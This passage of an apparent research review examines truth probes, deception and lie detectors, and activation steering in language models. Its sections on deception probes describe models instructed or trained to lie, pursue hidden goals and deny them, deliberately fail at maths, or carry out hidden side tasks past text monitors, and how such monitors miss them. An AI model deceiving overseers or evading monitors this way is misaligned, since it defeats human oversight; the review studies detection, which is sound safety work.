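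| Topic | Accuracy without "not" | Accuracy with "not" | With "not", after adding negated statements on the other topic to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored "not" completely would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right, so its accuracy on negated facts would be about 18%. The probes actually scored 37–41%, so "not" changed some of their answers, but far fewer than it should have.

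CCS did no better on pairs of statements and their negations, with an accuracy of 50–57% despite a low loss. At the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for statements without "not" and 0.04 for statements with it. So the probe had mostly learned to detect negation, which normalisation was supposed to prevent.

The normalisation may have failed because it only makes the averages of the two groups equal. The reported probe had a hidden layer, so it could use other differences, such as one group being more spread out. A linear probe would give both groups the same average score before scores are converted to probabilities, so it couldn't place every member of one group above every member of the other. It could still separate most of the statements if a few extreme ones balanced the averages. Levinstein and Herrmann say that their other set-ups had similar outcomes.

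Adding negations to the training data is easy, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. A probe could be tracking whether a statement is "true and commonly believed", or whether scientists accept it. Disputed claims would help separate these properties from truth, but researchers can't confidently label such claims as true or false.

### Likely text and true text

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets to separate truth from predictability, which often accompanies it. They used simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Truth correlated with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words.

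Negation reverses this relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. The correlations were −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words. A probe that works both with and without "not" can't be relying on predictability alone.

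Marks and Tegmark also made a dataset of text that states no facts and ends with either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. A probe trained on this dataset did well on the Spanish words, where likely statements are usually true, but worse than chance on datasets where likely statements are usually false. Probes trained on true and false statements did much better overall, so they must have tracked more than likelihood.

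The results were less clear when the researchers tried to change the model's verdict. They added a direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one, and had the model label the statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". An effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. Each direction here is the difference between two average activations:

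| Training data for the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction for likely text had a considerable effect, although its training data contained no true or false statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because the test used Spanish words, for which truth and likelihood almost coincide. Repeating the test with negated Spanish statements would have separated truth from likelihood. As with the Gemma experiment described earlier, the directions may also have changed only which word the model said.

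### A direction that flips with negation

Marks and Tegmark noticed a strange pattern in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction, and their negations separated in the opposite direction. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, set out to explain why truth probes fail on negated statements. They proposed that models use two directions, a general truth direction $t_G$ and a second direction $t_P$ that flips with negation. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, the activation is roughly

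$$h \approx \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 without "not" and −1 with it.

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country belong together? | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | $t_G + t_P$ |
| Paris is in Italy. | no | no | $-t_G - t_P$ |
| Paris is not in Italy. | yes | no | $t_G - t_P$ |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes | $-t_G + t_P$ |

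The value along $t_P$ is positive whenever the city is in the country, with or without "not" in the sentence. This direction could therefore represent whether the claim is true without the "not", or just an association between the two names.

A probe trained only on statements without "not" will learn something like $t_G + t_P$. If the two directions are perpendicular, its score for a true negated statement is

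$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

and its score for a false one is the same with the opposite sign. If $t_G$ is longer, the probe also works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, it performs at chance, and if $t_P$ is longer, it is consistently wrong. Training on equal numbers of both kinds of statement cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$. A summary of *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier based on this idea was right about 94% of simple statements, and that the two directions appeared in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

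*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. As the formula predicts, a probe trained on city statements without "not" almost always scored false negated statements above true ones in layers 4–10 (AUROC near 0), but it worked well on negated statements from the middle layers on. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two directions Bürger's group found describe a stage of processing rather than a fixed property of the model.

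Poulis and colleagues also say that early probes mostly capture sentence polarity, meaning whether a sentence contains "not". That can't be right as it stands, because none of the training sentences contained "not" and the probe separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4. The early layers must already distinguish pairing Paris with France from pairing it with Italy, but they don't capture how "not" affects the truth of the whole sentence.

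### Larger models and harder sentences

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that probes fail on negated statements more because of the models than because of the probes. They trained probes on statements without "not" and tested them on the negated versions, across six topics and eight models. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

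More capable models seem to represent truth more consistently, but the threshold for success was low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted. The researchers also used only one layer per model. For the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, they chose layers 12 and 13, close to the point where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. A later layer might have given better results. But the choice of layer probably doesn't explain why the 70B models did better, because the researchers probed them at a similar relative depth.

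Probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or". This looks like evidence that they track the truth of the whole sentence, but a much simpler score could do the same. Suppose a probe only counts how many of the two parts are true:

| True parts | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | true | true |
| 1 | false | true |
| 0 | false | false |

Every true "and" sentence has more true parts than every false one, and the same holds for "or" sentences. Bao and colleagues reported a separate AUROC for each kind, so a probe that counted true parts and ignored the connecting word could score perfectly on both. A better test would compare "and" sentences with "or" sentences that each have exactly one true part, since the "and" sentences are false and the "or" sentences are true.

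The probes also transferred from simple statements to exam and trivia questions. Putting three wrongly answered questions in the prompt just before the one being tested made almost no difference. This is some evidence that the probes weren't tracking how predictable the text was, because a model that continues the pattern should predict another wrong answer.

Bao and colleagues then used a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Of all the answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, so it removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. This is useful, but the natural comparison would be a filter based on the probability the model gives each answer.

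Probes do worse on some sentences that rely on the same simple facts. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such statements reached an AUROC of only about 0.82. A probe trained on lists of two cities was nearly perfect on those lists but scored 0.57 on lists of five. Most of the drop appeared with lists of three. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country without really counting.

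The probe may fail in these cases because it tracks how well the names fit together, and the number of matching cities doesn't by itself make such a sentence true or false. But the model may also be unable to count the cities before the sentence ends, which would leave no correct verdict for the probe to find. Poulis and colleagues didn't check the model's own answers, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

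Their experiments with arithmetic provide the best evidence that a probe can track more than word associations. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of city statement: plain, negated, and joined by "and". Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the probe must have scored at least 0.88 on the negated statements. Shared names can't easily explain this transfer, because the sums contain no city or country names. Likelihood can't easily explain it either, because Marks and Tegmark's results suggest that, among negated statements, the likelier ones tend to be false.

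### A colon, a full stop and the word "Answer"

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether asking about a statement changes the truth direction. The model read the statement either alone or between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For the simpler factual statements, the directions found with and without the question were almost at right angles. Different wordings of the question led to similar directions.

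The probe reads the activation at the last token, which is a full stop in one version and a colon in the other, so the punctuation alone could have changed the direction. To check this, the researchers replaced the colon after "Answer" with a full stop. The direction hardly changed, especially in the later layers, which rules out the last token as the main cause.

But this control doesn't show that either direction tracks truth. Within each version, true and false statements end in the same token, so that token could never have told them apart. The names in the statement, their association and the likelihood of the text all remain possible explanations for what the probe detects. The control also keeps the word "Answer", which turns out to matter:

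| Before the statement | After the statement | Direction compared with the statement alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | nothing | very similar |
| An instruction to read the sentence, or a nonsense phrase | "Answer:" | mostly different |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" or "Answer." | most different |

The direction changes most when the prompt includes both a question about correctness and a cue to answer it. The model may then be about to say "yes" or "no", and the probe could be detecting that upcoming answer. A prompt that asks for "TRUE or FALSE" gave much the same direction as one that calls for "yes" or "no", so the probe isn't tied to a single word, but it could still be detecting whether the model is about to agree. Having the model answer with arbitrary letters whose meanings change between prompts, as suggested earlier for Gemma, would help separate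 a verdict from the word that expresses it.

Including a question improves a probe's transfer in some cases. For example, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic worked poorly on simple factual statements without a question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one. However, a probe trained on statements alone is less likely to be reading the model's next word, because a statement doesn't call for a "yes" or "no".

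### When would a truth direction count as a belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The probe trained on arithmetic at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a good candidate to test against these standards, because shared words can't easily explain its success on statements about cities.

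**Accuracy** means that the probe should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. The candidate probe does well on simple facts and one-step sums. Its poor results on harder arithmetic count against it less, since the model may not have worked out the answer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with more than two classes, whereas the candidate must place every statement somewhere between true and false.

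**Coherence** requires a probe to give the same result for sentences that mean the same thing, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". The result should also reverse under negation and stay consistent when statements are combined. Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent probe shouldn't accept both "It is even" and "It is odd". The candidate handles "not" and "and" well on city statements. Paraphrases need a separate test, especially since Rizwan and colleagues found that models often place a paraphrase further from the original sentence than a similarly worded sentence with a different meaning.

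**Uniformity** requires one method of reading activations to work across subjects. The transfer from sums to cities is impressive, but the counting statements and the effect of "Answer:" are serious exceptions. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a method that reads different kinds of claim from different layers, as long as researchers can predict which layer to use. A direction that depends on the prompt is harder to reconcile with uniformity, because users can phrase a prompt in countless ways.

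**Use** means that the model relies on the representation as a belief when it generates text. Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper illustrates why a probe's accuracy isn't enough to show this. If your uncle is always wrong about the stock market, you can make good forecasts by reversing his. Your forecasts depend entirely on his views, but he doesn't believe them or act on them. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate verdicts from information that the model uses differently or not at all.

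The evidence for the candidate is weakest on this last standard. Poulis and colleagues didn't study the model's output, and Marks and Tegmark intervened on other models, using a task where a direction for likely text also had a large effect. Activation probes for lying don't provide this evidence either. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that they did much worse on models trained to lie, and concluded that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

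Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a test in which the model never has to output "true" or "false". Researchers tell the model that it is raining and ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. They then shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along the probe's truth direction, towards falsehood. If the model chooses the newspaper, which would still keep off some of the rain, the shift has changed its decision as a change in belief about umbrellas should.

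## Do honesty and deception probes detect the behaviour or talk of it?

A truth probe should detect whether a statement is true, while a deception probe should detect whether the speaker is using it to deceive. A joke may be false without deceiving anyone, and a salesman can mislead a customer using only true statements. To train a deception probe, researchers need examples of deception. The easiest way to get them is to tell a model to deceive, but this puts the word "deceptive" in the training data along with the behaviour.

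### The word in the prompt

Andy Zou and colleagues took honesty as their main worked example in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They compared a model's activations under instructions to be honest with its activations under instructions to be dishonest. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned such pairs into a deception probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works:

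1. Tell the model "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or give it the same sentence with "a deceptive person".
2. Make it begin the same fact both times, such as "The blue whale is the".
3. Record the activations over this text at one layer, leaving out the last five tokens of the fact.
4. Train a logistic regression to tell which instruction the model received.

Cutting the statement off before "largest" or "smallest" appears prevents the probe from using the statement's truth. But attention can still carry a trace of "deceptive" from the instruction to every later token, and a probe that detects only this trace would classify all the training pairs correctly. A fairer pair would include both words in each instruction, as in "an honest person, not a deceptive one" and "a deceptive person, not an honest one".

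Tests on other kinds of text are therefore more informative than training accuracy. The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 in scenarios such as insider trading, where a model trades on a secret tip and then answers its boss's questions about the trade. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested the probe on role-play, in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. They reported that it caught at least 96% of the deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones.

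Cooney could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a reply by its average score. With the threshold set from averages, the probe caught only 73.2% of deceptive replies. This drop is surprising because averages usually vary less than single tokens, which would tend to lower the threshold and increase detections. Some short ordinary replies could have had high averages, which would raise the new threshold but have little effect on the old one, because short replies contain few tokens.

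Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 variants of the probe on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. The facts do seem to matter little, but replacing an instruction about overt lies with one about white lies changes the wording as well as the intent, so the 70.6% could be due to either or both.

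In the same study, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one MASK example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who is supposed to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting or downplaying information. The model truthfully answered a question about known software problems, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. It could also be reacting to the prompt, which describes how to mislead a customer.

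Choosing the best instructions for each of ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but this choice used the test results. In a fairer test on 16 invented datasets, one for each type of deception, the probe trained for that type ranked in the top three for eight of the 16, compared with three expected by chance.

### Honest texts that look deceptive

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes can detect the topic of deception instead of deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this with texts in which Llama-3.3-70B isn't trying to deceive anyone. They used two of the published probes, one trained on the instructed pairs and one on role-play. Every text counts as honest, so any text a probe flags as deceptive is a false positive.

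| Test | Example | Texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | The model ironically calls the Mona Lisa "utterly-unknown" | 87–100% |
| "Wrong answers only" | It describes the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines | 87–100% |
| Recital | As an actor, it recites a student's false excuse | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | It claims that the human eye can see evil spirits | instructed pairs 4%, role-play 96% |
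| Alien | As a visitor to Earth, it names Russia as the largest country | below 36% |
| Paraphrase | It rewords an injured athlete's assurance that he is fit | below 36% |
| Translation | It translates a worker's false claim to be ill into Spanish | below 36% |

The ranges cover both probes, and the role-play probe had the higher rate in every test. The rates on a further test, called "counterfactual", were also in the 87–100% range, but the paper doesn't explain what that test involved.

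Sarcasm and "wrong answers only" are good tests for a deception detector but poor ones for a falsehood detector. The user knows that the statements are false, so a deception detector shouldn't flag them. A falsehood detector arguably should flag a text that calls the Mona Lisa unknown, even if nobody is deceived.

The recital is harder to classify. The actor deceives nobody, but the excuse is false and the student in the play is lying. A probe that recognises a character's lie would be right to flag it, but the flag wouldn't help someone monitoring the actor. The prompt also describes the student as "giving a fabricated excuse", so the topic of deception is present. Another problem with the role-play probe's result is that the probe may have seen some of the recited lines during training, since Gupta and colleagues took them from replies labelled deceptive in the role-play dataset.

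The alien example contains no falsehood, so a low rate there doesn't show that a probe can tell an innocent falsehood from a lie. The peasant example does test this, because his claim is false but he believes it. The role-play probe flagged 96% of texts like his, which suggests that it detects falsehoods or fiction. The other probe flagged only 4%, so falsehood alone doesn't trigger it.

The translation and paraphrase results are evidence against the simplest version of the topic explanation. The translation example describes a worker who knows that "deception might lead to disciplinary action", so a probe that merely reacted to such words should have flagged translations about as often as recitals. But the model also wrote neutral remarks around the translated or reworded lines, such as a comment that the tone was unchanged, and these may have lowered the average score.

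The instructed-pairs probe may respond when the prompt asks the model to say something untrue, which would explain all of these results. Sarcasm, the game and the recital all involve such a request. The peasant and translator prompts do not, because the peasant should say what he believes and the translator should preserve the meaning. The Boeing prompt invites the model to mislead, and the probe flagged a truthful answer to it. Matched texts could test this explanation. For example, the same actor could recite a true excuse, or the model could answer truthfully after an instruction to lie.

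Gupta and colleagues don't claim that their results apply to other probes or models. The exact rates also depend on the threshold, which Cooney found to be fragile for probes of this kind.

### Deception without an instruction

A probe that responds to requests for falsehood should do worse when a model deceives without one. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two situations in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each system prompt contained a scenario and a true fact, and the user then asked about the fact. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous version, it only gave the model an incentive to deceive. These are the results at layer 35, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive cases:

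| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, reply | Instructed, reply | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, reply | Instructed, reply | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous, reply | Spontaneous, reply | 0.934 |
| Instructed, end of prompt | Spontaneous, reply | 0.893 |
| Spontaneous, end of prompt | Spontaneous, end of prompt | 0.530 |

The perfect score in the first row is unsurprising, because the instruction reveals the label. In the second row, the probe was trained on spontaneous prompts, which contained no instruction to deceive, so it couldn't have learned to recognise one. It still classified almost all the instructed replies correctly, so the two kinds of deceptive reply must share something else that the probe detects.

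In the last row, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted deception barely better than guessing. This rules out another shortcut, in which the probe picks up suggestive words that are more common in the scenarios where the model deceives. The signal in the spontaneous replies must therefore come mostly from what happens once the model starts answering. It could still reflect style, such as vaguer wording when the model leaves something out.

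Transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception was weaker and depended on the task. The 0.893 comes from the best of several combinations of token positions. Luikham also trained probes on instructed replies to distinguish invention, omission and honesty. On spontaneous replies, these probes correctly classified 99.5% of the honest ones but only 16.4% of the inventions and 39.3% of the omissions. We would expect this if the probes relied partly on the instruction.

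The directions also overlap only in part. The cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions, measured over the replies, was 0.52 for invention and 0.44 for omission, while unrelated directions would give about 0.01. At a cosine of 0.52, the component shared with the other direction accounts for about 27% of a direction's squared length. A probe trained in one setting can therefore also pick up much that is specific to that setting.

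Luikham had GPT-4.1 Mini label the spontaneous replies. Its labels matched hand labels in 85% of cases for invention and 82% for omission. Some disagreements arose because GPT-4.1 Mini marked replies down for omitting details the user didn't need. Even if the labels matched perfectly, they would show only whether a reply gives a false or incomplete picture, not whether the model was trying to give one.

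### Why real deception is hard to label

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack reliable examples of strategic deception, the kind they most want to catch. In strategic deception, a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example, researchers need to know what the model believes and wants.

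A simple reflex can produce the same behaviour as deliberate deception. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One could check whether it gives up when the owner seems sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so regardless of what Alice believes.

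Role-play is another difficulty. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as expected, but it also described the agent's posture and steady gaze, as in fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The benchmark counts the reply as dishonest, although Gemini may have treated the request as a writing exercise.

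A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even when questioned. In contrast, models almost always dropped their MASK roles when asked to stop role-playing. Gemini's claim might therefore be sincere, in which case a probe that classified it as honest would be right.

Deception is easiest to label when a model writes out a plan to deceive before it answers. But every positive example in a dataset built this way would contain explicit talk of deception. A detector could score perfectly by recognising that talk, and then miss a model that deceives without mentioning it. Smith and colleagues say researchers would need examples of unspoken deception to rule this out, and those are the hardest to label.

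They also discuss detecting statements that a model knows to be false, whatever its reason for making them. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Such a detector would miss a model that misleads people with true statements.

### Training on known falsehoods

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) counts a statement as a knowing falsehood if the model believes it is false. It accepts three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation clearly establishes the fact, the model gives a different answer when nothing pushes it to change, or its training must have taught it the fact. The training data relies almost entirely on the first kind, because the text alone then determines the label.

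Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. About three quarters of them take an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label depends on whether the reply to this last question is false:

| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Is the reply false? |
|---|---|---|
| honest | Yes | no |
| honest | No | yes |
| deceptive | Yes | yes |
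| deceptive | No | no |

If the four cases are equally common, neither a deceptive first answer nor the word "No" predicts the label on its own. Adding separate weights for the two also fails, for the same reason as with the sentences about Paris and Rome, so the probe has to use their combination. This design is much better than the honest and deceptive instructions, where a single word is enough to predict the label.

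The method has another safeguard at test time. After an agent has acted, the researchers ask it something like "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They insert "No" and "Yes" as the reply in turn, and subtract the probe's scores:

$$\text{contrast} = f(\text{"No"}) - f(\text{"Yes"})$$

If talk of deception earlier in the conversation raises both scores by 0.3, subtracting one from the other removes that effect, but not an effect that depends on the reply.

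The researchers trained four types of probe, from a set of linear classifiers to a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers. For the main test they used SHADE-Arena, in which an agent uses tools to do an ordinary task. In some runs the agent is also told to carry out a hidden side task. The probe has to flag the agent's steps from the start of the side task onwards, but not its earlier steps or any steps in honest runs. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the individual steps.

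The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that reads the text of the agent's actions. On a second set of tasks, BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. On Qwen3.5-397B, one probe caught 25–28 percentage points more harmful steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3, and it was far cheaper to run.

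A false-positive rate of 1% per step is still high for long tasks. If errors on different steps were independent, an honest run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The researchers also set each threshold on the test data, and a threshold chosen in advance could do worse. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found that a mismatch between a detector's training data and the data it judges can raise false positives to impractical levels. Broad training data should help. On SHADE-Arena, the FIBS probes were still improving when the training set reached about 153,000 conversations.

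The probes did much worse on the smallest model in each family. With Qwen3.5-2B, changing the follow-up question shifted a probe's AUROC on SHADE-Arena by up to 0.33. With Qwen3.5 versions with at least 9 billion parameters, the shift was at most 0.06. The agent's actions were the same each time, so the small model's readings depended heavily on the follow-up question. Small models may also not keep track of whether their actions fit the user's request, which would leave the probe with little to detect.

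### What the controls exclude

The comparison with text monitors doesn't show that the probes detect more than the words in the context. The monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning or system prompt, while the activations could carry information from the instructions for the side task. A probe that detected only those instructions would wrongly flag the steps before the side task began, but information from the instructions would make a harmful step much easier to recognise. This is a legitimate advantage in practical monitoring, but it means the monitors aren't a fair text-only baseline.

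Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues also tested falsehoods that require knowledge of the model's beliefs. They kept only multiple-choice questions on which a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten. They then added an answer key as a hint and sampled replies that followed it and replies that didn't. They asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the transformer probe was almost always right.

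The honest and deceptive replies answer the same question with the same hint, so the wording of the prompt can't explain the difference between them. But the probe might be detecting only whether the reply matches the hint, and this design doesn't clearly rule that out. If the hint always differs from the model's usual answer, any reply that matches the hint is one the model changed, and comparing the reply with the hint is enough to identify it. Including questions where the hint agrees with the model's usual answer would test this.

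Another test used answers that models developed in China gave to politically sensitive questions. All four probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But another model judged which answers were false, and the researchers didn't check what each model believed. False answers that repeat an official position may also sound different from truthful ones, so this is weaker evidence that the probes detect lying.

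The most demanding test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Cooney built seven of them. On such models, a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions had a median balanced accuracy of only 0.52, although its AUROC was 0.75. The probe still ranked some lies above honest replies, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

The FIBS probes did better. On five of the eight models, the transformer probe separated false denials of the model's own goal from true denials of other goals with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997. The AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 for two models that conceal a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately fails at maths. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues argue that the maths model may not believe it has the goal when asked. They report in support that its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included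 an example of the behaviour. But the example also adds evidence of the goal to the text, so the higher score doesn't show what the model believed without it.

In a direct comparison, two models denied having the same goal in conversations with the same structure, but only one of them had it. The probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995, which rules out the wording of the denial as the explanation. However, the probe could have detected that one model was familiar with the goal from its training, rather than that it was lying.

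The eighth model provides some evidence against this. It steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so, but behaves normally for customers on a free plan. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers and only 2% of the denials to free customers. The model's weights and goal were the same in both cases, so familiarity with the goal can't easily explain the difference. But the conversations named different customer plans, and training had kept the model close to its original behaviour on the free plan.

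A simpler method is to ask the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare how likely it is to say "No" and "Yes". Across the eight models, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe. The probe did better on the agent tasks, where it caught more harmful steps at a 1% false-positive rate. On hidden goals, though, the probe's score may reflect little more than how likely the model is to admit the lie when asked.

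## Does steering change a concept or only the words that the model says?

Changing an activation gives better evidence of what a model uses than a probe or a readout does, but it can mislead in the same way. If adding a direction for "fake" changes a model's behaviour, the model may be treating the situation as fake, or the direction may only have made it write the word "fake" and then continue consistently with that text.

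### Adding, removing and swapping

The simplest intervention, steering, adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activation at one or more layers and positions. Ablation removes whatever the activation already contains along $v$:

$$\text{steering: } h \leftarrow h + \alpha v \qquad\quad \text{ablation: } h \leftarrow h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

The coordinate swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* exchange two concepts and leave the rest of the activation alone. The J-lens directions for the two words form the columns of a matrix $V = [v_s \; v_t]$, and the swap is

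$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ finds the two amounts in $c$ that together reproduce as much of $h$ as possible, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. Suppose the direction for "France" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "China" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2.3, 0.4, 5). The activation contains 2 units of "France", 0.5 units of "China", and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). After the swap, it contains 0.5 units of "France" and 2 of "China", which gives (1.7, 1.6, 5). A plain inner product with the "China" direction would have given 1.7 instead of 0.5 for the original amount of "China", because the two directions overlap.

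A J-lens direction makes its own word more likely, so if adding the direction for "China" makes a model say "China", that is weak evidence that steering changed the concept. More useful experiments test for outputs that depend on the concept but don't contain the word. The evidence is stronger if the model answers with its very next token, because then it can't have written the word first and based its answer on it.

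### Answers that need an unspoken step

Nanda's review of the J-lens work uses the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", where the unspoken step is "France". If swapping "France" for "China" inside the model changes the answer to "Beijing", the swap must do more than make the model more likely to say "China".

Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 questions of this kind, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from "8" to "6" when it was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs.

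The swap might still work by acting on the answer directly. The direction for "France" could overlap with the one for "Paris", or "Paris" could be roughly "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. In either case, swapping the answer should start to work at the same depth as swapping the intermediate step. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda considers this good evidence against both explanations. But the comparison covers only trials where the swap succeeded. In his team's replication on Qwen, the two swaps also worked about equally well on some of the prompts he looked at, so the result may not hold for easier questions or weaker models.

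Two other examples are harder to explain by overlap. In one, Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". After the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme had changed too. A direction that only made "light" more likely wouldn't also make "morning" more likely, unless the model was already choosing words to suit the planned ending.

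In the other example, the model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt said that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat or switch and then reply with a single character. The happy version produced "A" and the sad one "B". Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" directions between the two prompts flipped both answers. Making the word "switch" more likely doesn't by itself favour "B", so some later step must have combined the plan with the previous choice. A history ending in B would be a good check, since switching should then produce "A".

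Names that span several tokens offer another way to separate a word from its meaning. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude answered "Russian". Swapping the template-lens directions for the whole names "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the answer to "German". Swapping the J-lens directions for the first pieces of the names, "tch" and "beeth", didn't produce this change. This suggests that making Claude ready to begin writing a different name isn't enough to change what it infers from the name, though the directions for the fragments may also have been too weakly active for a swap to do much.

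Many swaps fail because the original concept's direction is only weakly active before the swap. In the earlier experiment that applied one swap to several questions, swaps at normal strength worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. Failures were concentrated where that direction was weak. The model may compute with small numbers in some other form, so a failed swap doesn't show that the model isn't using the concept.

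### Reports of an injected thought

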